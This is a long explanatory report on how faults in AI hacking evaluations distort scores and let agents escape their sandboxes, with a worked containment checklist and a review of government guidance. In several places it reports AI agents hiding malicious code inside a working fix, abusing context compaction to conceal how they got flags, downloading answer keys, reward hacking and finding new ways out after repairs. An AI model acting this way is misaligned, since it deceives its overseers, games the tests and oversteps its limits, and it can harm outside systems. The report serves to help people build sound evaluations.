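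Approved destinations can fill some of the gaps. Evaluators could let the agent read real reference sites on a set list, with a filter that blocks any request to log in, upload or post. They could also get an organisation's consent to let the agent attack one of its real systems.

Human approval can be practical if the connection is already narrow. If agents in 122 runs each made five requests that needed approval, and each request took two minutes to check, checking them all would take about 20 hours. The larger problem is delay, because long runs continue overnight and an agent would have to wait until somebody was available. Approval also fails if the reviewer can't tell what a request is for. The agent in AISI's most serious case hid its malicious code behind a working repair to the software, so a hurried reviewer might have approved it.

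A developer could combine these methods by running most attempts in a replica and a few with supervised access to real sites. Ten supervised runs would give only a rough estimate of how much that access adds to the score, but they could show engineers which outside resources the agents relied on. The engineers could then add copies of those resources to the replica for the next test.

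## Scores distorted by faults in the test environment

Faults in the test environment can make a cyber evaluation's score wrong even if the evaluation stays inside its sandbox and harms nobody. If a developer will pause training above a certain score, faults that lower scores are more dangerous, because they can let training continue when it should stop. Faults that raise scores can cause needless pauses, and after a few of those, staff may take the next alarm less seriously.

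### Tasks that nobody has solved

By August 2026, OpenAI's models had together solved 700 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and none had solved the other 198. If all 198 are impossible, no model can score above 78%, and a rule to pause training at 80% would never take effect. A model that solved 630 tasks would then score 70% on the full benchmark but 90% on the 700 tasks known to be solvable.

Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board in July, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the board when they were allowed to reason for longer. Giving agents more time is the obvious way to find out whether a hard task can be solved, but they can also use that time to look for a way out.

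A task that no model has solved may still be solvable. When Wang and colleagues published the ExploitGym benchmark in May, their runs had together solved 239 tasks and left 659 unsolved. Three months later, OpenAI's count implied that models had produced a correct answer for at least 461 of those 659. This comparison somewhat overstates the progress, because the May figure counts only attacks that used the intended weakness, while OpenAI's may include flags that models captured by another route. Even so, deleting the unsolved tasks in May would have removed hundreds that models could soon solve.

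A task can also look impossible when it isn't. One ExploitGym task uses a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The input that triggered it crashed only a version built for debugging and produced a harmless error message in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 identified the mistaken assumption in the engine that caused the crash and, over several steps, turned it into a working attack, though only with several of the browser's normal protections switched off. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up too early after deciding that a weakness could not be exploited. Opus 4.7 solved only 7 tasks, compared with 15 for the older Opus 4.6.

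Human judgments of difficulty may not help much either. Irregular sorts its challenges on real software by difficulty, yet GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. If experts' difficulty labels are such a poor guide to which tasks a model can solve, there is also some reason to doubt their judgment that an unsolved task is impossible.

The safest course is to report both figures, 70% and 90% in the example above, and to remove a task only when someone has found a fault in it, such as a missing file. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the ones most likely to reveal a new level of ability. OpenAI described the tasks in its decoy test as "most difficult or impossible", yet Astra solved a few of them.

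### Passing without the skill

Wang and colleagues took steps to stop models from passing without a real attack. They excluded programs that run scripts with access to the computer's files, because an agent could have read the flag with one line of script. They also stripped the test version of Chrome's JavaScript engine of functions that would have let an agent open the flag file directly.

Despite these precautions, agents used weaknesses other than the one under test. The table compares how many flags four models captured in total with how many they captured as intended.

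| Model | Flags captured | Intended weakness used | Overstatement if only flags count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 140% |

The overstatement varies so much that it distorts comparisons between models as well as totals. GPT-5.5 captured 3.2 times as many flags as GPT-5.4, but used the intended weakness only 2.2 times as often. A developer who compared two checkpoints by flags captured could similarly misjudge how fast a model was improving.

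The AI judges that read the transcripts can make mistakes too. For most models, Wang and colleagues used two judges, which agreed on 294 of 313 attempts, and people settled the rest. But for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, whose runs Anthropic helped to carry out, Claude was the only judge. In the comparison with human experts, Claude wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 attempts that had used an unrelated weakness. If it made that mistake at the same rate with Mythos Preview, about 5 of the model's 157 successes should not have counted, and its score was slightly too high.

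*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) turns precautions like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One group of checks covers whether an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Another covers whether the grader's result matches what the agent achieved. For example, a grader might treat a long delay in a server's reply as proof of a successful attack on its database, and so pass an agent that merely overloaded the server. The checklist also covers what a benchmark's builders should disclose about its known faults.

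Some of the faults Zhu and colleagues found were very basic. TAU-bench, a test of customer-service agents, accepted empty responses as correct on some tasks, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks. The team also applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a set of 40 tasks in which agents attack web applications with known weaknesses. The repairs that followed reduced the benchmark's overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. Zhu had also led the work on CVE-Bench, so even people who knew the subject unusually well had missed these faults.

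Faults in the test environment can distort scores more when a model is good at finding shortcuts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from reward hacking.

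### Answers the model already knows

A model can also score well because its training data included the answers or something close to them, which is called contamination. After Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, concern about contamination led OpenAI to test the model on 20 flaws that had become public between June and August 2026.

Astra scored 39.0% on the newer set, according to the commentary *GPT-6 Astra*. The 61-point difference could be due to contamination, but the new flaws may also be harder. The sample is also small, at twenty flaws. If Astra's success varies a lot from flaw to flaw, its rate on recent flaws in general could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%.

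An older model could help separate the two explanations if its training data ended before any of the flaws in either set became public. Suppose such a model solved 60% of the old flaws and 25% of the new ones. It could not have memorised either set, so the new one must be harder. If it instead solved 55% of the new flaws, the sets would be about equally hard, and most of Astra's drop would come from contamination. OpenAI has not published such a comparison. Its finding that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws is still useful, because memorised answers are unlikely to explain that improvement.

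Even without contamination, if two successive checkpoints both score 100%, a developer cannot tell from the scores whether the second is slightly better or ten times better.

New tasks also go out of date, because once the details of the 20 flaws are public, they can enter the next model's training data. A developer who tests checkpoints over several months therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks or a private set. Wang and colleagues had some protection against contamination because few complete solutions to their tasks were public. They also let the agents connect only to package stores and a few other tools, partly to stop them from searching for answers. But the lack of known solutions also means that nobody can say which of the 198 unsolved tasks are possible. OpenAI recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it starts work. A model that can name the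 faulty function without opening the source code has probably seen the flaw before.

### Memory, time and computing power

The harness affects scores too, usually by making a model look weaker than it is. When the record of a long attempt becomes too long for the model to read at once, some harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part with a shorter version that keeps what matters for the task. Without compaction, a model may lose access to a password it found hours earlier, and the evaluator may conclude that it lacks the skill to use one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better with compaction on the company's own cyber ranges.

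The grader should read the full record, not the condensed one. In the July evaluations, agents tried to abuse compaction to hide how they had obtained their flags. A harness can give the model the condensed record and keep the full one where the model cannot change it.

The token budget matters at least as much. OpenAI cites a test on one of AISI's ranges in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at 100 million. A gain of that size would raise a score of 30 to about 48, enough to cross a threshold of 40. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a score as performance under a particular harness and budget, not as the most the model can do.

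Time limits can distort scores because how much work a model does before the limit depends partly on how fast the company's servers produce its text. The same checkpoint could score higher when the servers are less busy. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 reached the two-hour limit on 36% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%.

In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with different limits on memory and processing power. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, compared with 0.5% without limits. A brief rise in memory use could make the system shut down an agent's container. Generous limits also let agents try solutions that need large programs or a lot of memory, so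 part of the gain came from making the tasks easier.

Most of those tasks did not involve hacking, but hacking agents can depend just as much on the machine they run on. ExploitGym allowed each agent four processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. A few agents searched for new weaknesses by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one breaks it. A faster machine can try more inputs in the same time.

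OpenAI advises choosing the harness according to the claim the test is meant to support. To estimate what a model could do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably build. To compare two models, they should give both the same tasks, tools and budget. A developer testing checkpoints needs to do both, because the decision to pause depends on the best a checkpoint can do, and the trend across checkpoints means little if the harness has changed. If engineers add compaction in May, the May checkpoint could outscore the April one without being more capable, so they need to retest the April checkpoint with the new harness. METR retested models when it moved its tests to new software and expanded its set of tasks.

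Reports of low success rates should also state the cost per attempt. If a model succeeds in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $20, an attacker would pay about $400 per success, which many criminals could afford.

### The Zero Energy setup error

In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far. The range simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems for managing office accounts, administrators and researchers. Its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model started on a machine with network access but no login, and had to obtain the stored form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

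GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) concludes that the two newer models can compromise a fairly secure network without human help, using routes that nobody had prepared.

A mistake in the router's settings gave the models an advantage that AISI had not intended. A model could forge the origin of its connections so that they appeared to come from inside the range. Help Net Security quotes AISI as explaining that this let a model reach protected services and the servers that manage logins without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a start "from a position of assumed compromise".

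The comparison between the models is still valid despite the mistake, because Sol had the same advantage and failed, which shows that an open route was not enough to succeed. AISI cautions that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up, according to Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026). But under the conditions of this test, the difference between Sol and the newer models is far too large to be chance.

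The result is also good evidence of what the newer models can do once they can reach a company's internal systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate from that position is probably at least 78%. Human security testers often start inside a network because real attackers regularly get in with a stolen password or by deceiving an employee. This test was harder in one respect, because the models had no password.

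These runs give much less information about breaking in from outside. If GPT-6.2 Astra could get past the outward-facing machines in only one attempt out of ten, a correctly configured range would have produced about one success in 12 runs. The true rate could be much higher, or zero. Because AISI planted no route, nobody knows whether the range can be solved from the intended starting position, just as nobody knows which of ExploitGym's unsolved tasks are possible. The measured times and costs, including GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours and $168, also leave out whatever getting past the outer machines would have added.

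AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. That forecast was for the range as designed, so GPT-6.2 Astra's result casts doubt on it but does not quite refute it.

Other features of the range also affected the result. AISI had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects login secrets, because it did not work well inside the simulation. Nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and the software lacked recent security updates. These conditions made the attack easier, while the lack of internet access made it harder. AISI also thinks that a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

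AISI describes the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. This is true in that a better harness or a larger budget could only reveal more ability. But the results don't show a minimum for breaking in from outside, because the router fault removed part of the work. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

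AISI will strengthen the isolation in the next version and test models starting both outside and inside the network. This is better than only repairing the router, because the gap between the two scores will measure how much protection the outer machines provide.

An engineer could have checked for the fault before the first run by trying to connect from the model's starting machine to every protected service, once normally and once with a forged internal address. Every attempt should fail. Normal attempts alone might have missed the fault, since the model had to disguise its traffic to get through.

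### A solution that must pass and an agent that must fail

A reference solution is a script that carries out the intended attack from start to finish. Running it tests the grader and the machines as well as the prompt, and if it doesn't score 1, something is broken. The script should run from the model's workstation, with the model's tools and the same memory and time limits, because a solution that works only on an engineer's laptop is little evidence that the test works.

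ExploitGym's builders had working attacks for the Linux kernel tasks from kernelCTF, a Google programme in which security researchers submit attacks on the kernel. They had none for most of their other tasks, and Zero Energy had no working attack either. Without one, an engineer with administrator rights can still check part of a test by reading the flag directly and submitting it. This confirms that the flag exists and that the grader accepts it, but not that an attacker could reach it.

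The opposite check uses an agent that should always fail. The simplest version just submits an empty answer, which would have exposed the fault in TAU-bench within minutes. A slightly better version searches its own workstation for anything that looks like a flag and submits that. If it passes, the answer was left on the workstation. Neither version will find a shortcut that takes skill to discover, so evaluators also need to read the records of what real models did.

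### Repeating runs and reading transcripts

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A single attempt would have had about a 70% chance of failing. Even after ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Counting partial progress helps distinguish a model that fails at the last step from one that fails at the first. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

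Repeat runs are expensive, so they are best used where they will change the answer. AISI has published a tool called optstop that keeps running a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough. The stopping rule has to depend on precision alone, because an evaluator who stops as soon as the score falls below a threshold will end up with too many scores below it.

Repeating a test does not correct for a fault that is the same in every run, such as the advantage that Zero Energy's router gave the models. Evaluators also have to be careful about which runs they exclude. AISI excluded one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated infrastructure problem had cut short, so the model's record is 11 out of 11 rather than 11 out of 12. That is fair if the model had nothing to do with the problem, but models sometimes cause such problems, as when agents at OpenAI caused an outage of the package store in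 July.

Reading transcripts is slower than the other checks, but it can find faults that nobody thought to test for. A small sample will usually reveal a common fault. If a tenth of a model's successes come from a shortcut, a reader who examines 20 successful runs at random has an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. Failed runs can reveal missing files, refusals, crashed containers and models that gave up early. They may also contain signs that a model failed on purpose. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this by letting it learn that high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test.

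Evaluators tend to examine surprising successes more closely than ordinary failures, which can make scores too low. Suppose a checkpoint passes 40 of 100 tasks, but 8 of the passes are shortcuts and 20 of the failures are on broken tasks. Its correct score is 32 out of 80, which is still 40%, even though 28 of the 100 results were invalid. An evaluator who checked only the successes would count the 8 shortcuts as failures, leave the broken tasks in and report 32%.

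## Australia's guidance and a check to run before testing

Many of the faults behind the 2026 incidents existed before the models took their first action, so an engineer could have looked for them in advance. On November 12, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published *Securing AI testing environments*, which covers this kind of preparation. It is mainly for the senior leaders who authorise hacking tests of AI models, such as chief information security officers.

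The guidance covers tests of how well a model can hack, and tests of models that an organisation may use in its own cyber defence. ASD concentrates on higher-risk tests, where the model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where someone has reduced its safeguards. This clearly includes a hacking test of a checkpoint with its filters off, but not systems already in production.

The Australian Signals Directorate's (ASD's) November definition of a harness includes the monitoring and infrastructure around a test, so securing the harness includes securing the sandbox. In July, ASD had used the word more narrowly, for the scaffolding that plans a model's work and gives it tools. The difference could matter if a contract makes a testing firm responsible for "the harness", because the November definition includes the network and the July definition may not.

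### Controls that work without the model's cooperation

ASD's first recommendation is threat modelling, in which testers go through every tool, permission and connection the model will have and write down how the model could misuse each one. For example, a package installer lets an agent download software, but the agent might also use it to run its own code or leave files for another agent to find.

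ASD also recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. A login that expires after eight hours is useless to an agent that finds it in an old log the next day, but staff need a fast way to cancel it in case an agent uses it at once. Operators should test their emergency shutdown procedures, and leaders should plan for monitoring, incident response and human oversight. It makes sense for whoever authorises a test to see evidence of these measures first.

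The guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. A prompt can make a forbidden action less likely, as it did in AISI's test of Astra, but blocking the connection prevents the action unless the model can get around the block.

Text that a model reads during a test can also override its instructions, which is called prompt injection. ASD considers this impossible to fix and urges controls in the harness instead, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. Hacking agents are especially exposed because they read a lot of text from unfamiliar machines.

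Clear instructions are still useful because technical controls also fail. But an engineer can confirm in seconds that a connection is closed, while measuring how reliably a new checkpoint follows an instruction takes hundreds of runs.

### Comparable guidance, and what is binding

Four weeks before ASD published its guidance, the US standards agency NIST and the US security agencies NSA and CISA published ten practices for preventing and handling incidents. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers training as well as evaluation. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to use that term for AI, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

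The US agencies give more detail about networks. They recommend a strict list of approved destinations, a monitored gateway for any access the agents need, and infrastructure that operators use once and discard. They also recommend that both people and AI systems attack the controls before operators rely on them, but that AI systems do so only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. The agencies expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. A near-miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without causing one. The agencies recommend that organisations establish indicators, criteria and severity scores for both.

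After an incident, operators should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting. They should also check that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A replay alone would not have been enough for OpenAI in July, because its rebuilt package store blocked the old attack but agents soon found another. If the incident happened during training, the recovery should neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows how easily a developer could make behaviour harder to detect.

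The UK's NCSC worked with agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand on the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which covers the design, deployment and operation of AI agents in general. In June, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on security practices for agents. Both documents came out before the July incidents.

None of this guidance binds a private AI developer by itself. ASD's separate Information Security Manual is compulsory for Australian government agencies and organisations that process government data, but generally not for others, according to iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills*. The US practices are voluntary, although existing duties to report cyber incidents still apply. National Law Review expects courts and insurers to treat the practices as a benchmark for reasonable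 conduct. The US practices can become binding if a contract requires them or if a developer writes them into the safety framework it publishes under California law.

### A constructed example

This example and its numbers are invented. A testing firm has built a CTF range based on Farrow Freight, the fictional haulage company. The range has five machines: the model's workstation, a tracking server, a mail server, a staff database, and a package mirror holding copies of the software the model may install. A gateway carries text between the range and the developer's model. The firm plans 200 six-hour runs of a new checkpoint, ten at a time, without internet access. Its engineers set the pass conditions below when they designed the range.

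| Check | What the engineers do | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| Network paths | List what each machine can reach, then what those systems can reach, until every chain ends | Every chain ends inside the range or at the gateway, which accepts only requests to the model |
| Connection probes | Try six routes out of each machine, as an ordinary user and as an administrator | All 60 attempts fail, and a control probe between two permitted machines succeeds |
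| Prompt | Compare every address, limit and factual claim in the prompt with the real network | Nothing conflicts, and the prompt marks every reachable machine as permitted or forbidden |
| Names | Search public registers and the web for every invented company, domain and package | No outsider owns an exact match or a close match in the same trade |
| Credentials | List every login and key, and try each on the firm's other systems | Staff created each one for this range, it expires within eight hours, and it works nowhere else |
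| Seeded events | Have a script attempt 30 forbidden connections at times the on-call staff do not know | The monitor flags all 30 within a minute and identifies the right run |
| Shutdown | Order the on-call engineer, without warning, to stop ten dummy runs | Within two minutes, no process is running, no connection is open and no login works |

The engineers use the list of paths to decide where to probe, and the results show whether the list is right. The six routes are a website's name, a numerical internet address, the system that looks up names, the package mirror, the gateway and a neighbouring run. The engineers also probe as administrators, because the model may take over a machine. The control probe checks that the probing tool works, because a broken tool would report 60 failures, which would look like a pass.

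A range that allows connections to approved sites needs more careful probing. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* describes a test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The testing firm had allowed some connections for package maintenance, which left GitHub reachable, and the model downloaded the benchmark's answer key from there. An engineer who tried a few arbitrary websites would probably have found them all blocked. She would have needed to visit each approved site and look for answers the model could download and places where it could post.

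Someone who didn't write the prompt should compare it with the network. If the prompt leaves out the mail server, the range fails this check, even though the server is fictional, because the model would have to guess whether it may attack the server. The names check fails if the search turns up a small real haulier with almost the same name as the fictional one. The designers then choose another name and update the prompt, the website and the email addresses.

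The engineers test the range's credentials only on systems the firm owns, because testing them on anyone else's would itself be unauthorised. Creating every credential from scratch, instead of copying a realistic one from an old project, protects outsiders better than any such test.

If the monitor catches all 30 seeded events, it probably catches at least 90% of similar events. If the engineers seeded only ten and it caught them all, they could be confident only that it catches at least about 74%. A capable model may disguise its traffic better than a script does, so the engineers also place a canary, a decoy machine that nothing legitimate ever contacts, just outside the range. Any contact with it means the boundary has failed. The US agencies recommend canaries for this purpose.

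During the shutdown drill, some of the dummy agents work as a team. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that a drill must include agents working together and must confirm that they have lost access to systems as well as stopped work. Otherwise, a scheduled job that one agent left on the mail server could keep running after that agent's container closes. The engineers then switch off the monitor to see whether the remaining runs stop automatically, because The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies want shutdown policies to cover monitor outages.

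These seven checks concern containment. To find out whether anyone can solve the task, the firm separately runs a reference solution.

### Signatures, failures and repeats

The engineer who carries out each check signs the result, and a second engineer, who did not build the range, signs to confirm that the evidence supports it. The developer's head of security then authorises the start, and can refuse even if every check passed but cannot approve a range that failed one. The US agencies likewise want runs to start only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, though they allow one risk assessment to cover several runs.

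If any check fails, all the runs stop. An overall score would be misleading, because passing the other six checks does not make an open connection any safer. After the repair, the engineers repeat all seven checks, because closing a connection might cut off the monitor, and a new company name changes the prompt. They also review any runs since the last full pass, because those runs may have had the same fault.

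The developer also needs a rule for its training run. If a broken range prevents a scheduled checkpoint test and training continues, the effect is the same as if the model had passed. The developer could decide beforehand to pause training if the evaluators haven't finished the test within, say, three days after the checkpoint is saved.

The check must be repeated in full after a near-miss, after a week without a full check, or after any change to the network rules, machine images, package mirror, harness, prompt or method of issuing credentials. People forget to report changes, so software computes a fingerprint of the whole configuration before each batch of ten runs, and the batch starts only if the fingerprint matches the signed one. A script also repeats the 60 probes and the domain search before each batch, because someone could register a matching name overnight.

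A new checkpoint may exploit a weakness that the previous one could not, even though the network is unchanged. The firm therefore holds a new escape rehearsal, of the kind Anthropic asks for, whenever the developer sends one.

### The record each run should leave

Even a careful firm will sometimes discover a fault months later and must then work out which tests it affected. SC Media's commentary on the Irregular incidents recommends keeping a dated record of every run, with the version of the environment or harness, the network access, the targets, the configuration of the model and its safeguards, whether customers shared any infrastructure, and where to find the evidence. The Farrow Freight record also includes the checkpoint's fingerprint and the signed results of the seven checks.

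Suppose the firm learns in March that version 14 of its package mirror could reach the internet. It has completed 2,600 runs for four customers since January. Its records show that 340 of those runs, for two of the customers, used version 14, so the firm can send both of them the run numbers the same day. Without such records, it would have to search transcripts, as Anthropic did. The records should include the probe results, because a configuration file shows only how engineers intended the environment to work.

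Firms also need to keep records long enough to investigate problems discovered months later. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. It also cites a breach that OpenAI reported to Australia after 84 days. An organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days would have had less than a week to save those from the second incident. Irregular's fault went unnoticed for about six months, so keeping records for at least a year seems sensible.

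When a model is tested during training, the evidence includes the model itself. The US agencies recommend preserving parameters, intermediate checkpoints and actions that the controls rejected, as far as an investigation needs them. Anthropic could re-run its models from points in the original transcripts only because it still had those models. A developer that routinely deletes old checkpoints to save space should keep any it has used in a hacking test.

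Storing transcripts for a long time creates a privacy risk, because a transcript from a run that escaped may contain a stranger's personal data. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile these recommendations with their privacy and deletion rules before an incident. The firm could limit who can read the transcripts and keep the configuration records for longer, since they contain little personal data.

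### When developer and tester are different firms

The public doesn't know how Irregular and its customers divided responsibility. ComplexDiscovery notes that the contracts are undisclosed and that there is no settled legal standard of care for AI evaluations. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May called for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, so for now contracts have to define them.

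In the Farrow Freight example, the testing firm is responsible for making sure the range matches its record and for stopping the runs. The developer is responsible for its decision to run a checkpoint there with reduced safeguards. Sibenco, in an Australian commentary on the incidents, points out that a company remains responsible for governing any function it outsources. The developer also knows the most about what the checkpoint can do and can withhold the model.

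When two companies share responsibility, each may assume that the other has checked, much as Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access. The contract should make one named person responsible for each check. The developer's engineers should repeat the 60 probes themselves, which takes minutes with a script and gives the developer better evidence than a certificate from the firm it is paying.

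SC Media's commentary proposes two contract terms for faults that emerge later. The tester would have to tell a customer about any serious defect in an environment used for the customer's runs, even if the tester found it while working for someone else. The customer could also ask the tester to check the customer's past runs for the defect. Limiting notices to these serious defects would avoid warnings about every minor bug. Small customers would benefit most, because large developers can usually get answers through their existing relationships with testers.

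Neither term protects outsiders whom a model attacks, because they are not parties to the contract. The US agencies recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if it used those systems only to reach others. The contract should specify who notifies them. The testing firm is the natural choice because it holds the network logs, but the developer should take over if the firm has not contacted the victim within a day of confirming the breach.

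### What the check can miss, and what it costs

Probes test only the routes that an engineer thought of, so 60 blocked connections are weak evidence against an unknown flaw. The list of paths is more useful here because it shows that an agent that took over the package mirror would still be inside the range. The gateway has to stay open for the model to work, so it deserves more of the engineers' time than the other routes.

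The check also goes out of date. The fingerprint can detect changes to the firm's own settings but not changes elsewhere, such as those a cloud provider makes to the underlying systems. Building a new copy of the range for each batch, from the same saved images, removes anything earlier agents left behind. Each copy still needs its own probes, because the surrounding network may have changed since the last copy was built.

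If the full check takes five and a half hours, including three to list the paths, it would use 8% to 11% of the 48 to 72 hours Irregular typically has for an evaluation. This delay matters when a developer is waiting to learn whether it can continue training, and it creates pressure to sign quickly. Developers can reduce the delay by having the range ready before they save the checkpoint.

Incidents also cause delays. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about nine weeks, or roughly 1,500 hours. A check of five and a half hours would save time overall if it prevented one such pause in every 275 evaluations. This calculation excludes any harm to outsiders. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* cautions that nobody knows what it would have cost to prevent OpenAI's incident, but notes that the response delayed frontier research and took staff away from other work.

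After dozens of passed checks, engineers may start signing off without looking closely. The firm can test for this by occasionally planting a harmless fault, such as an open connection to a dummy server or an unlisted machine, before a check. If the engineers miss it, the firm should repeat the earlier checks before it runs another model.
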